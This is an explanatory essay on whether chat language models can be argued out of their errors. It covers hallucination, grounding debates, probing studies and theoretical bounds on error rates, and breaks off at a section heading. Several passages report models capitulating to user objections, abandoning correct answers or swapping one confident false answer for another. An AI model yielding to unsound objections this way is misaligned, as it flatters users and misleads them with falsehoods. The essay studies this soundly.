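# Can a language model be talked out of its errors? Hallucination, missing knowledge and correction in conversation

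## What can a conversation change in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are two widely used products that run on such models. They answer questions, write code and hold conversations, but they also produce false statements as fluently as true ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, most experts agree that these systems cannot yet produce text without false statements with very high reliability.

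People who notice a falsehood mostly object, as they would with another person. Sceptics think this is useless because a language model has no real knowledge of the world and, once it has produced nonsense, nothing anyone says to it can put it right. The second claim does not obviously follow from the first, since a model might lack a fact and still accept it from a user, or have the fact and still not change its answer. Judging the sceptics' view requires knowing which part of a model a conversation can affect and what would count as putting the model right.

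### How a chat model produces text

What a model does with a text depends on its weights, a set of numbers (billions of them, in most models people use today) that fix how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculating units acts on the others. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts it at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the slightly longer text. In symbols, each step computes

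P(next token | all the text so far; weights)

and a whole answer is a few hundred such steps in a row.

The program usually picks the next token partly by chance. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The program draws among the candidates according to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At low temperature the program keeps to the most probable tokens, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero.

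Suppose a user asks a model for the year of the Tay Bridge disaster, in which a Scottish railway bridge fell in a storm. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to 1879, the correct year, and 0.3 to 1887, the year the replacement bridge opened. It will then answer 1887 about three times in ten. A user who gets 1887, asks again and gets 1879 has not necessarily corrected anything, because the second answer may differ only by chance.

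The weights come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next word, while an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The early guesses are close to random. To predict well across so many texts, the weights must encode a lot of information about what the texts describe, and this information is the model's stored knowledge. (Sceptics dispute, among other things, whether it deserves the name "knowledge".) After pre-training alone, the model can continue a text but is not much good at answering questions.

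A second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. They also ask people to rank alternative replies, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the higher-ranked kind more likely. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass an automatic check. Many recent models learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The model generates these steps like any other text, and each one becomes part of the text from which it computes the next.

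### What an objection alters

All of this training happens before the conversation starts. During the conversation, the weights of today's chat products stay fixed and only the context changes. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next words, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* also counts the response in progress.

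So when a user objects to "1887", the text to the right of the bar in the formula gets longer, but the weights beside it stay the same. The model computes its next tokens from the question, its own wrong answer and the objection. The objection can make "1879" far more probable, but it cannot change whatever in the weights made "1887" probable or remove the wrong answer from the context.

Adding text to the context can make up for knowledge a model lacks. If the user pastes in an encyclopedia entry on the bridge, the model can answer from the entry even if it never stored the date. In many products, software searches the web or a document collection and adds what it finds to the context. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds web access and other components to several models.) But the context is temporary. Anthropic compares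 it to a working memory, as distinct from the texts the model saw in training. Once the entry is removed, a model that never stored the date lacks it again.

In practice, an AI agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow (The Memory Company, 2026). *Learning on the Job* proposes distilling each episode into written rules, storing them outside the model and fetching them when they seem relevant. This method also adds to the context and leaves the weights unchanged.

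One obstacle to letting a model learn directly from each conversation is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) offers a training approach meant to reduce it, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a "sleep" phase that moves material from the context into the weights. The model takes no input during that phase, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, which treats the method as research that Google has yet to ship. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, and that its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Nobody appears to have replicated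 the result, and the model made its edits in a special session with practice problems and a programming workspace, not in reply to a user who complained. Weights therefore stay fixed because of how companies currently run their products, not because they must, and the sceptical claim would need restating if the practice changed.

### Errors and objections

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

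The strict sense is more useful for questions about correction. A hallucination is a false statement made without any sign of doubt, such as "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1887." If the model replies "I don't know when it collapsed", that is an abstention, which may annoy the user but doesn't give them a false belief. "I'm not sure, perhaps 1887" falls between the two, because it is wrong but expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues also divide hallucinations into semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects, and confabulations, which persist however the question is reworded.

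Objections also differ in how informative they are. A bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", carries no evidence. Informative feedback, such as "1887 is when the second bridge opened", identifies the mistake, gives the right content or points to a source. Either kind can lead to capitulation, which means dropping an answer because the user objects, whether or not the objection is sound. For example, a model capitulates if it correctly answers 1879, the user says "That's wrong", and it replies "I apologise, it was 1887".

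An objection to a wrong answer can end in three ways, and an objection to a right answer can do damage in one. Staying with the bridge:

- Wrong to right. The model has answered 1887. The user points out that this is the date of the replacement, and the model changes its answer to 1879.
- Wrong to another wrong answer. The model has answered 1887, the user asks whether it is sure, and it apologises and offers 1878, the year in which the first bridge opened.
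- Wrong kept. The user writes that 1887 looks too late. The model replies that 1887 is the correct date.
- Right abandoned. The model has answered 1879. The user insists on 1887, and the model thanks the user and agrees.

(A right answer can also survive, of course, which is what one hopes for.)

A challenged model may also replace one wrong answer with another. This is easy to overlook because the model has admitted a mistake and produced something new, which looks like progress to the user. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) counted these new errors separately in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*. They gave five models about 5,000 maths word problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, and followed each answer with a challenge in one of three wordings. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had got a solvable problem wrong, it kept the old error in 57% to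 59% of cases, depending on the wording, reached the right answer in 12% to 24%, and made a new error in 20% to 29%. Claude had failed only about 2% of the 2,511 solvable problems, so these percentages are based on roughly fifty items and could easily shift in a larger sample. Still, counting only changed answers would have combined the corrections with new errors that were about as common.

### Three tests of a correction

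Checking whether the answer becomes right is the simplest test of whether someone has talked a model out of an error, but it is also the easiest to pass for no good reason. If a model reverses its answer to any yes-or-no question as soon as the user objects, it will correct every error the user challenges but also abandon every right answer they challenge.

Hence a second and harder test: the model should yield to sound objections and resist unsound ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the arithmetic that ties the two halves together. In Lee's experiments a model answers a four-option question, reads "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", writes a reply and then commits to a final option. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy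 is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

since only the wrong answers can gain and only the right ones can lose. Objecting raises accuracy exactly when *a* is below c/(c + k). For the model that always reverses itself, *c* and *k* are both 1, and if it starts at 80% accuracy, a round of objections costs it 60 percentage points.

The same problem occurs in real cases, though less severely. When challenged on a set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 12.8% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.2 points, because 76.6% of its first answers had been right, which left many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Looking only at the errors would have made the challenge seem a success. With 500 questions, the margin of error runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 2.4, so the case illustrates the arithmetic but does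 not establish that the challenge did harm.

Net accuracy does not settle the second test either, because it does not show why an answer changed. A bare challenge contains no reason to prefer one answer over another, so if the model moves to the right answer for a good reason, that reason most likely comes from working through the question again in its reply. Lee had the models take the most probable token at every step of that reply, which all but rules out a correction by chance in sampling. Another check is to suggest a wrong answer on purpose. One of the challenges that Lachenmaier and colleagues used was "Shouldn't it be 36?", with a number they had picked because it was not the answer to any of the solvable problems. The challenge looks like informative feedback, but its content is false. To pass the second test, a model has to reject that suggestion and then accept a sound correction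 from the same user in the same tone.

The third test is whether the correction lasts, first through the rest of the conversation and then into the next one. Within a conversation, the correction stays in the context alongside the error, but it may not stay there until the end. A context has a maximum length, and Anthropic notes that a chat interface can remove the oldest text first, in which case an early correction eventually drops out of what the model reads.

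A new conversation starts without the text of earlier ones, unless the product carries something over. ChatGPT has carried information over since April 2024, at first through a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 system, in which a background process gathers information from many past chats and adds it to new ones as context. The system's stated purpose is to keep track of the user's preferences, projects and constraints, so it may or may not save a fact such as the date of a Scottish railway accident. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can correct what the system remembers, that it does not retain every detail, and that temporary chats create no memories. One user's memory personalises that user's chats, so it does not help someone else who asks about the bridge.

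A correction can reach all users only if the developer trains it into the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and by default does not train on those of business customers. A correction typed today could therefore contribute to a later model, along with a vast number of other conversations. If a later version gave the right year, the user who typed the correction would not be able to tell whether it had helped.

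## Why might a model without grounded knowledge be beyond correction?

Fixed weights and short-lived contexts are features of today's products, and companies could change them. Many sceptics think the trouble goes deeper. On their view, a language model has only ever had text to learn from and has never come across a bridge, so it contains nothing about bridges that a user could put right. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

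1. A system that learns only from text has no access to what the text is about. It lacks grounding, a connection between words and things (in this argument, a connection through perception or action).
2. Without that access, the system has no beliefs about those things.
3. Correcting an error takes a belief to change and something to check it against.
4. A conversation supplies only more text, and text is no check for a system that cannot connect it to anything.

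Therefore talk can change the words a model produces, but it cannot correct the model.

Sceptical authors defend the claims about access and belief at length but say much less about correction. Most of them wrote about systems that developers have since replaced.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that language models lack access to meaning comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand someone is to recover *i* from *e*. The intents concern things outside language, such as windows or bank accounts, so a system given only expressions has only one half of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text could supply the other half.

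In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion, O sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that sort of thing, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks. O cannot help, because he cannot connect the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

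Bender and Koller's story extends easily to correction, though they do not discuss it. Suppose A escapes and telegraphs that the advice was useless because the sticks were too short. To O, this is just another string. He has seen how B responds to complaints, so he can apologise in B's style without any idea what was wrong with the sticks.

Bender and Koller also typed a plea about the bear into GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" That result is now dated, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because they intend the argument to hold for any amount of text.

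The argument covers fewer systems than it first seems to, though. By "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict strings. They grant that other training could teach some meaning, such as training on photographs alongside text, or on reading tests in which people have marked how one passage relates to another. They also accept that a learner has "partial grounding" if it can recognise and interpret unit tests, the snippets of code that specify which output a given input should produce. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from human rankings and automatic checks in post-training. One can argue about whether a ranking counts as contact with the world, but these models are not language models in this strict sense.

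### Fluent and clueless

Marcus and Davis made a related complaint, based on examples, in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). They gave GPT-3, the successor of GPT-2, a story in which someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They argued that GPT-3 had learned which words go together but had never inferred that grape juice is a drink. In other words, it had no world model (an internal representation of how things are and how they change) from which to produce its answers.

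Marcus and Davis knew that rewording could cure the error. When they presented the story as a quiz about mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the options, GPT-3 chose "safe". They gave this little weight, since nobody can know in advance which wording will work. As a point about reliability that is fair. It is weaker as a point about knowledge, because a semantic illusion like this one suggests that the information was there all along. (Only suggests: with two options GPT-3 had an even chance of being right by luck, and Marcus and Davis describe a single success.)

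In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), the cognitive scientist described how GPT-3 had given serious answers to a series of nonsense questions. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. If he was right, objecting to a model's errors is unlikely to work, because a system that cannot detect gaps in its knowledge cannot take an objection as a sign of one. Hofstadter attributed the problem to missing concepts, though he thought that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day form concepts and recognise absurd questions. But *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited research in which large models estimated how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. So even then, "cluelessly" was too strong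 a description of language models in general.

### Indifference to truth

Another argument for the sceptical conclusion concerns motives. Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit", and some philosophers have since used the word in a precise sense taken from Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. These philosophers call bullshit hard if the speaker wants to mislead the audience about what he is trying to do, and soft if he does not.

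"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that the program produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design is the best guide to them, and it is designed to produce text that looks as though a person wrote it, rather than to tell the truth. Whether the bullshit is also hard depends on whether a program can intend to pass itself off as a person, which the paper admits is controversial. The paper objects to the word "hallucination" partly because the word encourages people to try to correct the program's beliefs and repair its inputs, as if it had misperceived something. On this account even a correct answer is bullshit, so if a user gets ChatGPT to change 1887 to the correct year, 1879, the new answer is still bullshit.

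Even if a language model has no concern for truth, its answers could still track the truth, as a weather vane turns with the wind without any concern for it. Proponents of the bullshit thesis allow that ChatGPT may do better than chance, because people write more truths than chance would produce and true continuations are therefore likelier than false ones. Whether such a model also responds better to sound objections than to unsound ones has to be measured, because an account of its motives cannot settle the question. The thesis's account of how models are designed is also incomplete for current models, since it describes training to imitate human text but omits the rewards that developers give for answers that pass a check.

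### A proof that language models are not factual

The most formal version of the sceptical case is a theorem in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023), presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP. The set-up matters because it is easy to read too much into the theorem.

Let R(x) be the state of affairs that a sentence x describes. Let V be a function that assigns 1 to every state of affairs that obtains and 0 to every one that does not. Many such functions are possible, one for each way the world might be, and V₀ is the one that fits the actual world. A model is factual, in Bouyamourn's sense, if

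V₀[R(x)] = 1 for every sentence x that it produces.

A single false sentence is therefore enough to make a model non-factual. The model itself produces whichever x has the highest probability f(x | C, P), given its training texts C and the prompt P. The assumption that does the work is that truth-values are nowhere in the data:

f(x | C, P, V) = f(x | C, P) for every V.

The sentence a model computes as most probable may still be false. Suppose the model outputs "The Tay Bridge fell in 1879." Imagine two possible worlds with the same training texts and the same prompt, one in which this sentence is true and one in which it is false. The model computes the same output in both, so its computation doesn't rule out that the actual world is the one in which the sentence is false.

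Bouyamourn then shows that cleaning up the training texts would not provide the guarantee. Even if every sentence in C were true, the model could write a new sentence that resembles true ones without meaning the same as any of them. For example, it could combine "The first Tay Bridge fell in a storm" and "The second Tay Bridge opened in 1887" into the false claim that a Tay Bridge fell in a storm in 1887.

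The proof is correct given its assumptions, but it varies the world while holding the texts fixed, and in practice texts change with the world. Had the bridge fallen in 1881, newspapers and encyclopedias would have printed 1881, and a model that learned from them would probably give that year. Bouyamourn writes that the theorem shows only that models always can hallucinate, not that they always do. How often they do is a statistical question, which the next section takes up. By the proof's standard, a historian who learned the date from books is not factual either. The proof also assumes that every sentence unambiguously describes exactly one state of affairs, which is not true of ordinary English.

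Bouyamourn's remedy requires every model output to paraphrase something in a body of verified evidence. In his procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, the model generates a candidate sentence and a separate step compares it with the evidence. If the sentence matches, the program prints it; otherwise it prints "I don't know." The evidence can come from cameras and other sensors, or from an online encyclopedia, because the encyclopedia's authors have already made the observations and written them down. The drawback is that the system can say only what someone has verified.

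The remedy proposed with the impossibility result relies on text for checking, but it leaves that checking to a filter outside the model. An ordinary user who types "It was 1879" has no such filter. The theorem applies to the prompt that contains this correction just as it applied to the earlier prompt. The user therefore has no guarantee of a true reply, though one may still be likely.

### Can words have meaning without contact?

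Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the sceptics' starting point. Piantadosi and Hill deny that words in general get their meaning from reference, the link from a word to a thing. People understand "justice", though there is no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They can even recognise things they have never thought of, such as a postage stamp made of glass or one larger than a house, because people would still buy it and attach it to mail to have it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts. The octopus has parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like.

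A model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They do not claim that models have human concepts in full, and they treat reference as one aspect of meaning that matters for some words.

If they are right, a model without perception still has something to check an objection against. For example, a user might object that 1887, the model's date for the collapse of the first bridge, is when the second bridge opened. A model that correctly relates "collapse", "replacement" and "opening" can work out that the first bridge must have fallen before its replacement opened, so its answer of 1887 is suspect.

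Such a check establishes consistency, which leaves room for the sceptic to object. A story in which a bridge opened in 1885, fell in 1887 and reopened in 1894 is coherent whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, and that relations among concepts cannot pick out the ones that fit our world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory that derives meaning from inference needs some interaction with the world.

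Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning needs reference, but argue that a speaker can refer to something without having had contact with it. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, namely that he proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke repeats it in a text message. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Although Luke has never met Peano and everything substantive he believes about him is wrong, he can refer to him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

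The words of a model that learned from the same sentence might refer in the same way, if the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, since membership may require some intention to use words as others do, and they don't claim to know whether models have one. They discuss only whether the model's words refer, and don't argue that the model itself does.

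Luke can be corrected without having contact with either man. He got his error from one line of text, and if somebody writes back "No, that was Gödel", he will be right from then on. The sceptic can reply that Luke has beliefs and a model has none. That may be true, but the objection then depends on what a belief is, not on the missing contact.

The sceptic also needs the model's words to mean something to somebody. If "The Tay Bridge fell in 1887" were as meaningless as the ants' tracks, it would not be false, and there would be no error to complain about. The sceptic can most naturally reply that readers supply the meaning, as A does for the octopus.

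Coelho Mollo and Millière examine what it would take for a model's internal states to be about something. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: ties to objects in the world, to perception and action, to other words, to what conversation partners share, and to a store of knowledge. They argue that only ties to the world can make the states about something, because in the other four cases one representation depends on another, and what that other representation is about still has to be explained.

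In some theories of representation, an internal state must meet two conditions to be tied to the world. First, it must carry information about a thing, and the system must use it because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke alone doesn't represent anything. Second, the state must have acquired this function through selection or learning. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and because they have a function, they can fail at it. A neuron that fires when no edge is there misrepresents the scene.

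Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that some language models meet these conditions, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback. They add that cameras are neither necessary nor sufficient, and offer a thought experiment against the octopus argument. In it, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network learns to continue the recordings. The network's words would have all the links to sights and movements one could want, but it would still have learned from records of other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does.

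They expressly do not claim that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth or falsity. But if their view is right, a model can contain something that is wrong by its own standard, as a misfiring neuron is. So even if the sceptic is right that a model has no beliefs, it would not follow that there is nothing in it to correct.

Specialists still disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. It also describes a reply by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks the question is empirical and that people should examine what the models represent instead of relying on thought experiments.

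### Looking for a world inside the network

Researchers can test what a network represents by training it on a small artificial world, where they know exactly what it should represent. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on move lists from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network learned to predict the next move without ever seeing a board or a rule. The researchers then trained a probe, a much smaller program, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and it did so with few errors. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built something like a board and was using it to predict moves.

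Othello-GPT's internal board changed with every new move in the list, while its weights stayed fixed. This matters for conversation because it shows that text in the context can update a world model, at least when the world is as simple as a 64-square board.

Charles Jin ran a similar experiment with programs that steer a simulated robot, as Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports. Early in training, his model produced random instructions. Halfway through, its grammar was right, but its programs did not control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it began to write correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe could tell which way the robot was facing from the model's internal states. Because a probe might learn to work this out by itself, Jin changed what the instructions meant and checked whether the probe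 adapted. It did not, which suggests that the model had been tracking the robot. This does not refute Bender and Koller, however, because Jin's training data included the programs' inputs and outputs, the kind of evidence they had already conceded could supply partial grounding.

Evidence from models that learned from ordinary text bears more directly on the dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 saw small grids made of text characters, each labelled with a word such as "left" or "north" for the position of one special character. After seeing examples for a few of these words, GPT-3 could apply related words missing from the examples, even when the experimenters rotated the grid, while smaller models could not. A handful of examples in the context was enough for GPT-3 to connect words it knew from text to positions on a grid it had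 not seen before.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found contrary evidence that is especially relevant to correction. They trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York to see whether it would form a map of Manhattan. According to Communications of the ACM, the model planned usable routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its internal states, they found flyovers that do not exist and direct connections between streets that do not meet. These errors were hardly noticeable while the streets were open, but when the prompt included closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

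A road closure gives the taxi model accurate feedback, in a form it can process, that its usual route will not work. The model had given good routes before, but it could not use this feedback properly because working out a detour takes a map and its map was wrong. A chat model with a patchy picture of some subject might fail in the same way, answering the standard question well but going wrong when the user explains what is different this time. How far this carries over is uncertain, since the taxi model learned only routes. Its failure is also hard to blame on a lack of contact with the world, because it was trained on traces of real cars in real streets. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, interviewed by Communications of the ACM, thinks that language models have working hypotheses about some parts of the world alongside shallower rules of thumb, and that neither amounts to a master model.

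### Does missing grounding make correction fail?

Even if the sceptic is right about grounding and a chat model's words connect to nothing, a wrong answer can still become right. A printed timetable has no beliefs, but the railway company can correct a misprint in it. Similarly, if A telegraphs that the arm of the catapult has to be bamboo and later asks what it has to be made of, even the octopus can reply "bamboo".

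Sceptics can answer that O has changed its words without understanding any more than before. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) accepts that models can become more accurate by criticising and revising their own output. But she writes that their corrections seem mechanical and bring no understanding, whereas a student who learns from a mistake fits it into a wider understanding of the subject. She may well be right, but this view makes understanding part of what "correction" means, so no improvement in a model's answers could count against it. A corrected answer is still enough for somebody who only wants the date of the disaster.

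The harder test, yielding to sound objections and resisting unsound ones, does require something to check against, and here the argument leans on its last premise, that text is no check. As a general claim this is false. Nobody alive saw the Tay Bridge fall. A historian who rejects 1887 does it by comparing documents, and a model can compare what the user says with its stored knowledge, with the rest of the context, or with a calculation it writes out. In formal mathematics the checking can be complete without anyone looking at anything. Communications of the ACM describes Google's AlphaProof, in which a language model wrote proofs in a formal language and a verifier rejected them until one worked. (It adds that the arrangement suits chatbots badly.)

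The sceptic is right that text isn't enough to settle some other questions. A model that receives only text can't tell whether the user's kitchen window is open, so it has to take the user's word for it, as a friend on the telephone would.

How well models use the checks they have is a matter of degree. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B was nearly three times as likely to give up a wrong answer for a right one as to abandon a right one. The challenge was the same in both cases, so the model distinguished wrong answers from right ones to some extent, if only because it held the wrong ones less firmly, but not well enough to raise its accuracy. This pattern would be unexpected in a model that was completely indifferent to truth or in one with dependable judgement.

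Whether a correction lasts depends on where it is stored, not on whether the model is grounded. A model with cameras and a robot body but fixed weights will lose a correction once the text drops out of its context, just as a text-only model does. A text-only model that could store the correction in its weights would keep it, even without grounding.

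## How does a missing fact become a confident false answer?

Bouyamourn's theorem shows that a language model can always produce a false sentence, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or on which subjects. Some questions get false answers almost every time. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

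*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident false answers in two steps. Pre-training produces a model that guesses where its stored knowledge has a gap. Post-training never quite removes this habit, because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

### Guessing as good prediction

Suppose the training data include an obituary with the words "Jean Ramsay, a Dundee shopkeeper, was born on". A date comes next, because the writer knew it. In pre-training, the model's penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that follow. A model with no information about Jean Ramsay minimizes its expected penalty by spreading its probability across all the dates of the year. Putting most of it on "a date nobody remembers" would greatly increase the expected penalty, since obituaries rarely continue that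 way.

When a user asks for the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data, the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates. The program then picks one at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365. The answer still reads as if its writer knew the date, because the model learned to predict sentences written by people who knew the birthdays they were writing about.

A model can give confident false answers about birthdays because they follow no pattern and the training data mention most people's birthdays rarely or never. Spelling doesn't cause this problem because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, and the capitals of countries don't because they appear often in the training data.

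### A floor under the error rate

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with sorting it. They divide the plausible strings a model might produce into a set V of valid ones and a set E of false ones. They assume the training texts contain only valid strings, which favours the model because real training data contain plenty of errors. The sorting task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, is to tell valid strings from false ones when half come from the same source as the training texts and half are picked at random from E.

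Any language model can do the sorting. Accept a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false strings, and reject it otherwise. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of items it sorts wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it accepts and the total probability those strings have in the training texts. The ratio of valid to false strings, |V|/|E|, is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. So a model produces falsehoods at least roughly twice as often as it misclassifies strings as valid or false.

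The inequality holds because both kinds of sorting mistake are associated with false output. The sorter accepts a false string only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. That string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting task, hence the factor of two. The sorter rejects valid strings when the model gives each of them very little probability, even though they may make up a large share of the training texts. When δ is small, the total probability of rejected strings is about the same under the model as in the training texts. The valid ones can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, so the rest goes to false ones.

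A single unseen birthday makes a good check. Leave abstention and leap years aside, so that there is one true date and 364 false ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the sorting task, hence err_iiv = 1/2. No date clears the threshold, hence δ = 0. The formula then gives

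err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 ≈ 0.99725

and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726.

### Facts that appear once

We can use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays a set of training data leaves out, even though nobody can list them. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once. The share of sightings that are of species seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species, so that chance is about 20%.

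Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, by which they mean facts whose correct answers are random and independent of each other. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with a response. Call a question a singleton if it appears exactly once with a real answer, as opposed to "I don't know", and let sr be the number of singletons divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method ends up with a model for which

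err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of false answers to question c, 364 in the case of birthdays.

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the correction terms, which are subtracted from it. With 100 million birthday statements, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so the guaranteed floor for a calibrated model is 18.0%. The floor falls to 7.7% with one million statements, and with ten thousand it is negative and so guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that the floor is close to the best possible. With 100 million statements, some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time.

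A model might memorise every fact that appears only once in its training data. The errors come from questions about people who never appear there, and the singletons only indicate how common those questions will be. The figure also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often texts mention them, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

The 2025 bound improves on the one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. The older bound assumed some regularity in facts and their probabilities. *Innovation* (2026), which adds further lower bounds, points out that without the assumption about probabilities, the older bound no longer guarantees any minimum rate of hallucination once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

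In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the 2025 paper's work "entirely theoretical". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, cites later measurements that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. However, real facts are seldom as arbitrary as the birthdays in the theorem. For example, the opening dates of the two Tay Bridges narrow down the year the first one collapsed.

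Some hallucinations don't come from missing facts. Scholars' publications are mentioned on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model stores these facts poorly even though the data contained them. In another of their examples, which requires no outside facts, DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

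### What δ leaves out

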